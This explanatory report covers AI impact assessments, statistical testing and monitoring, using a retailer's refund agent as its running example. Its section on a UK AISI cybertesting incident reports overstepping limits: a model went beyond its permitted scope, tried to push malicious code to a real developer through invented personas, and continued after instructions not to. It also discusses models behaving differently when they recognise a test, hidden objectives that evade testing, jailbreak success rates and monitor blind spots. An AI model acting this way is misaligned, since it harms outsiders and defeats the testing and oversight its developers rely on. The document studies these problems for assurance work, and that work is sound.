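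The organisation completes the assessment itself, largely decides who sees it, and decides whether it can stop a deployment. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the approval procedure should specify who signs off and when someone outside must validate the result. If the person who signs off also wants to launch, the assessment will rarely stop a deployment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations can't be certified against ISO/IEC 42005, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, so a supplier that advertises an ISO/IEC 42005 certificate is either mistaken or trying to mislead its customers.

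### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on the deployer, not the developer. As set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, it covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It has six parts:

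- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the kinds of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to publish them or to wait for an answer before launching, though the regulator can act against a dangerous system under other parts of the act. Like the other high-risk duties, this duty won't apply until December 2027, and the refund agent will probably never fall under it.

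The retailer is more likely to need a data protection impact assessment, which European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This assessment can delay a launch, because the retailer must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains.

The two assessments overlap, and the amendment to the act on EUR-Lex now lets deployers refer to one in the other or copy parts across. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by campaign groups, accepts that this could save duplicated work but warns that some deployers will declare the data protection assessment sufficient and skip the rest. EDRi says that most organisations concentrate on data security in data protection assessments, although some harms come from automation itself. For the refund agent, such an assessment would deal thoroughly with the disclosed address but could easily miss the wrongly refused refund,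 which involves no data leak.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% taken off its risk score. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale. Level I means hardly any impact, Level II moderate impact, Level III high impact and Level IV very high impact.

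Higher impact levels bring more requirements, such as stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions. One tool for managing employment insurance work scored 30 points, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it at Level I, which requires no peer review.

The department answers the questions when it starts designing the system and again before launch, then publishes the final results online. No score rules out a launch, but the directive behind the tool, as first issued in 2019, also required approval from the head of the department at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV.

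In the scoring, questions about impact are worth 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and a perfect record elsewhere would score 31% and land at Level II. No real system would have quite that pattern, but good answers on one subject can still offset a severe harm on another. The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question, a team that has never looked into a danger can get a better result than a team that looked and found one.

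Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's impact assessment. A department can consult nobody, earn the other 67 points and still pass the 80% threshold, which is just under 62. An earlier version gave consultation even less weight, at 2 of 46 points. The officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

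Anyone can reuse the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* tool, so the retailer could use its questions, most of which are good, and ignore the total score.

### How assessments turn out in practice

Because Canada publishes its assessments, researchers can compare them with what people say about the systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system approves some applicants' eligibility automatically and leaves every refusal to an officer. The immigration department rated it Level II overall and described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system never refuses anyone.

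Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, so the published assessment contains little about how the sorting works or whom it affects. It mentions bias tests and audit trails, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. The department had consulted academics, the privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, but Das and colleagues do not list applicants among those consulted.

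The researchers then read applicants' Reddit posts, many of which were about waiting. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and couldn't decide whether to risk another application after a refusal. Others had job offers that would expire. The assessment had treated refusal as the harm to avoid, but a system that speeds up simple cases may still hurt the people it leaves in a slower queue.

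It is unknown whether this system did harm. The study is weak evidence that it did, because only about 5% of the 3,227 posts collected were relevant, people with a bad experience are probably more likely to post, and applicants can't see whether software or an understaffed office caused a delay. The study is better evidence that the assessment overlooked a kind of harm that applicants could easily have described.

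*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian impact assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to explain them and little about why the tool might do harm. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied Canada's public register of 409 government AI systems and found that its entries describe the technology but tend to leave out the discretion and training of the staff who use it.

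Europe has less to study, since the Article 27 duty hasn't started. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports what privacy professionals said in interviews about fundamental rights assessments. Five said they had done one, but only two of them named a method. One interviewee worried about "invading some other team's scope", which suggests that no team may be clearly responsible for an assessment covering all rights. Interviewees also found risks to human rights hard to measure. More encouragingly, one organisation had teams attack its AI systems to look for such risks, which is closer to testing than to filling in a form.

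None of this research measured how often an assessment changed or stopped a system. The visa system is one small example of the process bearing on a design decision. Peer reviewers suggested trying more complex models, and the department replied that it would keep its simple decision trees because it could explain them. That reply is sensible and on the public record, but the system didn't change. A reviewer of the refund agent's assessment should ask for the list of changes, which would include the missing addresses, the link to a clerk and two new claims.

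### The missing probability

The assessment still contains no evidence about how often the refund agent fails. According to CMS, ISO/IEC 42005 calls for the likelihood of each impact as well as its size, but the likelihood has to come from outside the assessment. A team without test results will tend to write "unlikely" beside "reveals an address" because nobody remembers it happening.

The score from a Canadian-style questionnaire barely reflects how often an agent makes mistakes. If two versions of the refund agent had the same purpose, data and permissions, but one made ten times as many mistakes, their answers would be nearly identical, and so would their scores.

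Some organisations rank their risks by multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score. If both scales run from 1 to 5, a rare disclosure to a violent partner (5 × 1) ranks equal to a trivial delay that happens daily (1 × 5). If the likelihoods are guesses, the ranking depends on those guesses. The retailer does better to keep severity separate and leave the likelihood column blank until it has results to put there.

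## Testing: how much evidence is enough and whether it carries over to use

The retailer left the likelihood column of its impact assessment blank until it had test results. Tests can fill it in, but supporting the claim about the refund agent takes tens of thousands of tests, and the results may not hold when real customers use the agent.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent does harm in a fraction p of its conversations, and the retailer runs n test conversations that are independent of one another and similar to real ones. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is below 5%, an agent that bad would rarely produce a clean result, so the retailer can rule it out with 95% confidence. For small p this gives the "rule of three":

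> 95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate of harmful actions is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, testers need 29,956 tests without a harmful action. A thousand such tests rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. At 50,000 conversations a month, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean about 150 harmful conversations, which is 30 times the limit.

A single harmful action in the tests doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the number of tests required to about 47,400. The retailer has to decide in advance whether to run 29,956 tests and allow no failures, or run 47,400 and allow one. If it plans 29,956, sees one failure and continues to 47,400, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

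The longer test is less likely to fail a good agent. Suppose the refund agent's true rate of harmful actions is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than it needs to be. It would still fail the 29,956-test version by chance about 26% of the time, but it would fail the longer version, which allows one harmful action, only about 8% of the time.

When a team fixes a failure, it creates a new release, and the clean tests so far were tests of the old one. Some of them may still count if the retailer can argue that the fix changed nothing else, but that is often hard when the fix changes a language model's instructions. A team that keeps fixing and retesting until it gets a clean result may also get one by chance and wrongly trust it. If the fixes do nothing, an agent at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each round and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds.

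The smaller limits in the assurance case need more tests:

| Harm | Limit | Clean tests needed | The same number of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful action | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 18 days |
| Unauthorised payment | 8 in 100,000 | about 37,400 | 3 weeks |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 2 in 100,000 | about 149,800 | 3 months |
| Disclosure of where a customer lives or will be | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5 years |

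The last row is out of reach, so that claim rests on the agent not having customers' addresses.

Restricting the agent can also reduce the number of tests needed for the other rows. Only 10,000 of the 50,000 monthly conversations concern refunds. If the payment system rejects any refund unless the customer has opened a refund request on the website, payments can go wrong only in those conversations. The limit for payments is then 1 in 2,500 refund conversations, and the retailer needs about 7,500 clean tests of refund conversations instead of 37,400 covering all conversations.

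Somebody also has to check each test for harmful actions. At two minutes a transcript, a person would need about 1,000 hours to check 29,956 transcripts, so the retailer will probably use a program or another AI model as a grader. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful actions, the retailer needs a quarter more tests. More tests won't reveal a kind of harmful action that the grader always misses.

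These limits are familiar in other fields. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered flight-control software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They also showed that when the only evidence is a period without failures, the chance of another equally long is only about even. By that reasoning, after 29,956 clean tests the retailer would have about an even chance of getting through its first 18 days without a harmful action.

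Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about twelve and a half years.

The retailer can test much faster, because a test conversation takes about a minute and it can run hundreds at once. It could easily finish 30,000 in a day, but it would have trouble thinking of 30,000 different ones.

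### What repeated tests are worth

Running 300 scenarios 100 times each is easier than writing 30,000 different scenarios, but it provides less evidence about how an agent will handle new cases. The repeats are useful because a language model's output varies from run to run. However, an agent that has correctly handled the same case of a broken vase 99 times will probably do so again, and the hundredth run doesn't test how it handles a different case, such as a teapot bought as a gift.

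Statisticians measure this with the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.1 means, roughly, that if one run of a scenario fails, any other run of it has about a 10% chance of failing. With m runs of each scenario and a correlation of r, the tests are worth about this many independent ones:

> total tests / (1 + (m − 1) × r) = 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 2,750

So 30,000 clean tests rule out only rates above about 1 in 920, or 54 harmful conversations a month. The first ten runs of each scenario are equivalent to about 1,580 independent tests, and the remaining 27,000 runs add the equivalent of fewer than 1,200 more. However many times the retailer repeated its 300 scenarios, the results would never be equivalent to more than 3,000 independent tests.

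The 0.1 is a guess, and the retailer can't check it if the tests produce no failures to compare. The retailer could instead compare near misses, such as refunds that the agent attempted and the payment system rejected. If these cluster in a few scenarios, harmful actions probably would too.

The retailer's own records are a better source of variety, since its clerks have answered thousands of customers. The opening message of each conversation can start a test, once somebody has replaced the personal details. The rest of the conversation is harder to reuse because the agent won't reply exactly as the clerk did, so another AI model usually has to play the customer after the first message. Simulated customers tend to be more patient and coherent than real ones, which makes the test a bit too easy.

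### Judging the whole run

Test results also depend on what the grader checks, and many benchmarks check only whether the agent reached the right result. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) reanalysed 456 published test runs in which agents handled customer service for a telecoms company. The benchmark's own outcome check failed 231 of them. Huang then added a program that checked each run against company rules, another that checked whether the facts behind each action still held, and a simple warning system. Together, these additions flagged 176 of the 225 runs that the benchmark had passed, bringing the total flagged to 407.

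In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. In another, it read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a top-up that made sense only if the data had run out.

Not all of these flags mark harmful actions by the retailer's definition, because some rule violations would have harmed no one. The warning system agreed with the benchmark on 161 runs, against 93 expected by chance, but Huang attributes this to shared labels, so it is not independent confirmation. Huang also does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as compliant.

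Suppose that in a test the refund agent refunds the right amount for a returned kettle but never checks that the kettle arrived. A grader that checks only the payment would pass the test. But an agent that skips this check would also pay a customer who had returned nothing. The retailer should therefore count the skipped check as a near miss, fix it, and have the grader read the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.

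### Attackers choose the worst case

The rule of three is valid only if the tests and the real conversations are drawn from the same population. Attackers violate this condition because they look for conversations in which the agent fails.

Suppose a particular lie works on the refund agent, but only one ordinary customer in a million would tell it. The agent would almost certainly pass 29,956 tests drawn from ordinary conversations. Then a fraudster finds the lie by trial and error and posts it on a forum. If 200 people use it the next month, the agent takes 200 harmful actions, 40 times the limit. The test result was correct for the kind of customers it sampled, but it didn't measure the risk from people who learned the lie on the forum.

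Testers therefore have to attack the agent themselves (red-teaming) and adapt their attacks to its defences, as a real attacker would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to talk models out of their rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The developers had mostly tested against fixed collections of old attacks, and a defence can block those without being any harder for an adaptive attacker to beat.

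The 90% is close to a worst case. The researchers had plenty of computing power and knew which defences they faced, whereas somebody trying to cheat a shop has only a chat window and may lose their account. Public competitions are closer to real use. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues describe one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, and some led to unauthorised data access or improper financial actions. But when they turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

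Models have improved since. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a later competition that focused on instructions hidden in material that agents read. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. When Anthropic later released Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, it reported that the model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

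A low success rate per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. So some targets seem to have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly, and an attacker who can choose the target will pick the weaker ones.

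For these reasons, the retailer shouldn't add its attack tests to the 29,956 and report one rate. Reporting the testers' effort and results is more informative: "Three testers who had read the agent's instructions spent ten days each. They got four forbidden refunds in the first week. After the fixes, two new testers spent another week and got none." A reader can then judge whether the retailer's likely attackers would try harder. The testers should cover every path in the threat model that starts with an attacker or a dishonest customer, and have time left to look for paths that aren't in it.

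The retailer can also limit what a successful attacker gains. If the payment system holds any refund after the third in a month on one account, even a lie that always works gains at most $600 per account. The retailer still can't state with 95% confidence that attackers will stay under 1 in 10,000 conversations, because no sample of attackers represents the ones who will turn up. For people who try to cheat, the claim has to rest on the payment system's rules and a judgement about effort.

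### Eight assumptions about the thing being tested

Even without attackers, a test result applies to real use only if the tested system behaves like the deployed one. In their review of military testing practices, Richard and colleagues found that established methods rely on eight assumptions about the system, and that agents weaken all of them. The refund agent is a long way from a command post, but each assumption has an equivalent in the shop. (The examples are invented.)

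| Assumption | How it could fail for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Testers can set bounds on what the system might do | The agent combines permitted steps in an order that nobody planned |
| Testers can specify what goes into it | Customers send sarcasm, photographs of receipts and three complaints at once |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | The courier adds a new field to its tracking data |
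| It behaves the same way each time | The same complaint gets a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday |
| Evidence about it stays current | The tests took place in March, and customers write differently at Christmas |
| Its objectives stay the same | With an angry customer, the agent starts to favour ending the argument over following the policy |
| Results for the parts add up to a result for the whole | The refund agent and the warehouse agent each pass alone and fail together |
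| People can supervise it | Clerks who take over a conversation see only the agent's summary, which leaves out its mistake |

The paper leaves supervision for later research. It concludes that testers can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. A claim can be limited to a well-defined task, with rules that software enforces while the agent runs. Testers can judge the agent's whole course of action and measure how much it varies between runs.

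The retailer has already done some of this. The agent starts each conversation with an empty memory, so it is the same in the 40,000th conversation as in the first. It uses a fixed version of the model, and the payment system enforces several of the rules. Each of these choices helps old test results stay relevant. A retailer whose agent remembered past conversations would have to show that its tests still described the agent a month later.

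Richard and colleagues also recommend that anyone who can't get the evidence set conditions under which the approval expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The refund agent's claim already has an end date and a list of changes that void it. After reading the table, the retailer might add a change in the courier's tracking data to that list. It can check some of the other assumptions only by measuring how often the agent fails with real customers.

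### Agents that behave well alone

Richard and colleagues warn that testing agents one at a time, though easiest for a retailer with several, can give misleading results. Outputs that are valid for each part of a system can conflict when the parts work together, and some behaviour appears only in the combined system, where it is hard to trace to any one part. Agents that hand work to one another also act faster, which leaves people less time to respond between a failure and its consequences.

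Suppose the warehouse agent marks a return as "arrived" as soon as somebody scans the box, but the refund agent treats "arrived" as confirmation that somebody has looked inside. Each agent follows its instructions in its own tests, but together they refund a customer who sent back an empty box.

A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have correctly concluded that they rarely cheat when working alone, but that result would have been nearly useless for predicting what a team of them would do.

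The two agents exchange only reports of arrived parcels, which limits what can go wrong between them. If the retailer later let its agents share notes on how they settled difficult complaints, one agent's note that "describing the item as faulty gets the refund through" would reach all the others, and a shortcut that one agent took once could become common. Before making that change, the retailer should test several agents together, with one deliberately set up to cut corners.

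### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In separate tests for sabotage, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to, though they may not have been thinking about the difference until then.

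The clearest dispute about how this affects test results followed an incident at AISI in July 2026. The institute was testing how well AI models could hack into simulated computer networks, and had deliberately left the internet connected and the models' safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs, and attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

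In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. It invented several people to pressure the developer to accept the code. The developer never did, and AISI found no real harm.

AISI then tried to find out whether other models would do the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and with outsiders the model was supposed to leave alone. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

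| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much better. Anthropic and AISI both found the improvement in analyses published on the same day in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's summary, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

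AISI has good reason for its doubt, because the models that behaved best were also the most likely to have recognized the exercise as an alignment test. In the reasoning it wrote as it worked, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it much more often.

Suppose that training had changed nothing, so Opus 5 still attacked in 60% of the runs in which it didn't suspect a test, and that it never attacked when it did suspect one. It would then have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to bring the overall attack rate down to 1%. That is possible, especially since models don't always write down what they have noticed, but it is a high rate.

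*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), collects figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator with access to a model's internal workings looks for awareness of being tested that shaped one of the model's choices. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5 had been that aware in AISI's exercises, awareness would account for only about a third of the drop. However, the audits used different scenarios, and AISI's may have been easier to recognise as tests. Training therefore probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody can yet say how much. As cheema complains, Anthropic reports how often its latest model is aware of a test but hardly estimates how much that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

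Another AISI experiment gives reason for caution about the low rates, whatever caused them. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, using a simulator in place of the internet. They also edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section to the notes with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

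Six of the seven models in this replay often went ahead with an attack that they described as harmful when asked. They included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which had almost never attacked in the 100 exercises. Only Opus 5.5 held back, and the researchers think its awareness of the test may partly explain that. The replay gave the models a plan that was already well advanced, which apparently made a big difference. Under a third set of conditions, in an Anthropic assessment reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

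Mythos 5.1 therefore scored 0.3% in one test and about 30% in another. The tests counted slightly different things, but a buyer who saw only one of the figures would have a very wrong idea of how much the model's behaviour depends on the situation. Anthropic's own checks before release had not predicted the pattern either. It had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its behaviour, and AISI's exercises separated the two by 60% to 8%. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher.)

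A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also do things it would avoid in real life, because it believes nobody can get hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were made up, which was true, and this makes its 32% hard to interpret. But a model can be wrong about this. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

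The retailer's tests are probably easy for the agent to recognise, because of details such as a customer named Test User 14 or a complaint sent one second after the order. Realistic names, dates and typing errors help a little. The retailer can also measure how recognising a test affects the agent by running the same conversations in two versions, one that looks real and one that is obviously a test. Harmful actions will be too rare to compare, so it should count something more common, such as how often the agent bends the policy for a sympathetic customer. If the agent is stricter in the obvious version, the retailer should trust its other test results less.

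None of this affects the safeguards outside the model. The order database returns only the signed-in customer's orders, whether or not the agent notices that the customer is fictional.

### Hidden objectives

Evaluation awareness leads to a more general objection to testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that such tests are good enough for other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model *can* do something. But they object that laws and standards increasingly call for assurance that a model has no hidden objective, and that developers offer test results as if they provided it.

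Passing tests is no evidence against a hidden objective if a model with one would never reveal it, but it can be strong evidence if the model would occasionally slip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in an average of one in 1,000 tests. Only about 0.7% of such models would get through 5,000 tests without a slip, so a clean result should reduce the reviewer's estimate from 5% to about 1 in 2,800.

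How much behavioural tests show therefore depends on how well models can hide things, and the tests can provide some evidence of that. Researchers can ask a model to conceal something and see how often it succeeds. A model that is good at concealment might pretend to be bad at it, but a model that is bad at concealment would struggle to keep up such a pretence. The first claim in Anthropic's safety case addresses the same question. The company's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". "Cannot verify" is therefore right if it means that the tests cannot provide proof, but too strong if it means that they provide no evidence.

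Seth and Sankarapu also want developers to let outside testers examine the insides of models. One method uses a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million answers the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about 99 alarms in 100 would be false. A probe also learns from examples of deception that researchers already have, and a hidden objective might not look like any of them.

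Seth and Sankarapu also cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective that another team had planted. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did better than one that lacked access to its data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having the data. Seth and Sankarapu say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

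Their argument matters most to the developers of powerful models, whose safety claims depend partly on the models' objectives. The retailer can't inspect the model it rents, so it would be unwise to claim anything about that model's objectives. It has promised only to keep two kinds of harm below a limit. A model with a hidden objective could still write a persuasive reason for a refund that the policy forbids, and it might do so only with real customers, where the retailer's tests would never detect it. But the model can't send a receipt to a stranger, pay the same refund twice or look up an address that the database doesn't return.

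## Monitoring the agent in use

The retailer tested the refund agent only on invented customers. Once the agent serves real ones, the retailer can watch what it does. A monitor is a person or program that examines the agent's actions in use and flags suspected failures. The retailer wants one both to catch failures in time to limit the harm and to find out whether the safety claim still holds.

How quickly monitoring must work to limit harm depends on the type of harm. The payment system can hold a suspicious refund for an hour while a clerk reviews it. But once a customer has read a stranger's name in the chat, the disclosure can't be undone, so a check for disclosures has to run before the reply is sent.

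The retailer doesn't have to test the claim quickly, and could read March's conversations in April. But it can't use the number of alarms to estimate how often the agent does harm unless it knows what share of the harmful conversations its monitor finds.

### What to log

The retailer needs roughly the same records for both purposes but uses them differently:

| Record | Use in catching a failure | Use in testing the claim |
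|---|---|---|
| Inputs, meaning everything the agent read | Spotting an instruction hidden in a message | Checking that real customers resemble the ones in the tests |
| Tool calls, both attempted and completed | Holding a refund before the money leaves | Counting near misses, such as refunds that the payment system rejected |
| Permissions at the time | Noticing one that nobody approved | Confirming that the agent stayed within its operating conditions |
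| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy | Knowing which release to switch off | Leaving out conversations with other releases |
| Approvals, with the clerk's name and the time taken | Finding the person who can explain a decision | Measuring how often clerks catch a bad refund |
| Outcomes, including complaints and bank disputes | Reversing a payment | Counting harm that comes to light weeks later |

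The software around the model should write these records. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an agent that controls the evidence about its own actions produces a polished form of self-assessment. If the refund agent writes "customer sent a photo of the broken vase" in its summary, the retailer still needs the photo to check that claim.

Even a complete log can't reveal every error. Huang proves that if two runs look identical to a checker and only one of them breaks a rule, the checker can't be right about both. Suppose the warehouse agent wrongly records that a kettle has arrived, and the refund agent pays. The log is identical to that of an honest return, so no monitor that reads only the log can find the error, and someone has to count the kettles in the warehouse.

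Logs also create a privacy risk, because a searchable record of everything the agent read may contain more personal data than the agent could disclose. Customers mention illnesses, divorces and deaths when they explain returns. European data protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The retailer can replace names with customer numbers, limit who may search the text, and delete the text long before it deletes the tool calls and versions. But if it deletes the text after 30 days, it can't investigate a bank dispute that arrives after 90. Keeping the text for six months might be a reasonable compromise.

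Logs can also help protect privacy. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes AudAgent, a tool that turns a written privacy policy into rules and checks an agent's recorded behaviour against them. According to the survey, simplifying the policy's conditions can lose some of its meaning.

### Whether the logs answer the questions people ask

After a harmful action, an investigator wants to know how the decision was made as well as what happened. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) lists eight things that a record should establish about a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data or resources it touched, which versions were running, and how far anyone can verify all this.

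The benchmark has 64 invented cases, with records in eight formats. In 56 cases, Solozobov deliberately left something out or made the records contradict each other. He then used simple rules to judge whether the records were sufficient. A rule that accepted any case with a trace (a step-by-step recording of the agent's run) was wrong in 75% of cases. A rule that accepted any case with a ledger, such as a signed log, was wrong in 50%. Both rules failed every time the missing item was the policy or the proof of who had authorised the action. Two stricter rules accepted only the eight complete cases and made no such mistakes.

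The 75% doesn't show how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov chose the mix of cases. A rule that accepted every case would have been wrong on 87.5% of them. Avoiding false acceptances is also easier than finding the gap. Solozobov's own scoring program made no false acceptances either, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly.

The retailer can run a similar exercise in an afternoon by picking ten old refunds and asking someone from another team to answer the eight questions using only the logs. If the log records a $180 payment but not which version of the refund policy applied that day, nobody can tell whether the payment was unauthorised, so the retailer can't count its failures.

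### False alarms and random reviews

Suppose the agent is exactly at its limit, with 5 harmful conversations among 50,000 in a month. The retailer's monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which sounds good. On average it produces:

> 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true alarms
>
> 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking every alarm, at five minutes each, takes about 42 hours a month. The retailer can spare that time, but the work is dull, and the person doing it will find only false alarms for days at a time.

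A stricter setting might catch 70% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. Each month, the retailer would then get 3.5 true alarms and 50 false ones. It would avoid nearly all the review work but miss one more harmful conversation. That may be worthwhile for wrongful refunds but not for disclosures. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* treats setting such thresholds as part of the assurance work, because a monitor's outputs are fallible estimates.

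The retailer might instead read 500 conversations chosen at random, which takes about as long as checking the 500 false alarms. The chance that a sample of this size includes at least one of the five harmful conversations is:

> 1 − (1 − 500/50,000)^5 = 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

Finding no problems in a random review of 500 conversations is almost no evidence that the agent is within its limit. If the agent were right at its limit of five harmful conversations a month, about 95 such reviews in 100 would find nothing. At ten times the limit, or 50 harmful conversations a month, 61 in 100 would still find nothing. Random reviews are better at finding common faults that the monitor wasn't set up to detect.

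### What "no incidents found" is worth

Now suppose the monitor runs for a month on all 50,000 conversations and finds no harmful ones. The rule of three still applies, but only the conversations in which the monitor would have noticed harm count towards the total:

> 95% upper limit on the harm rate ≈ 3 / (conversations × detection rate)

| Share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches | What a clean month rules out |
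|---|---|
| 90% | Rates above 1 in 15,000 |
| 60% | Rates above 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Rates above about 1 in 1,700 |
| Unknown | Nothing |

With a monitor that catches at least 60%, one clean month supports the claim about as well as the 29,956 clean tests did, and the customers are real. With an unmeasured monitor, a clean month supports nothing, because a broken monitor would also have found no incidents. (Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, which missed the false police tip, shows how easily a large search can overlook something.)

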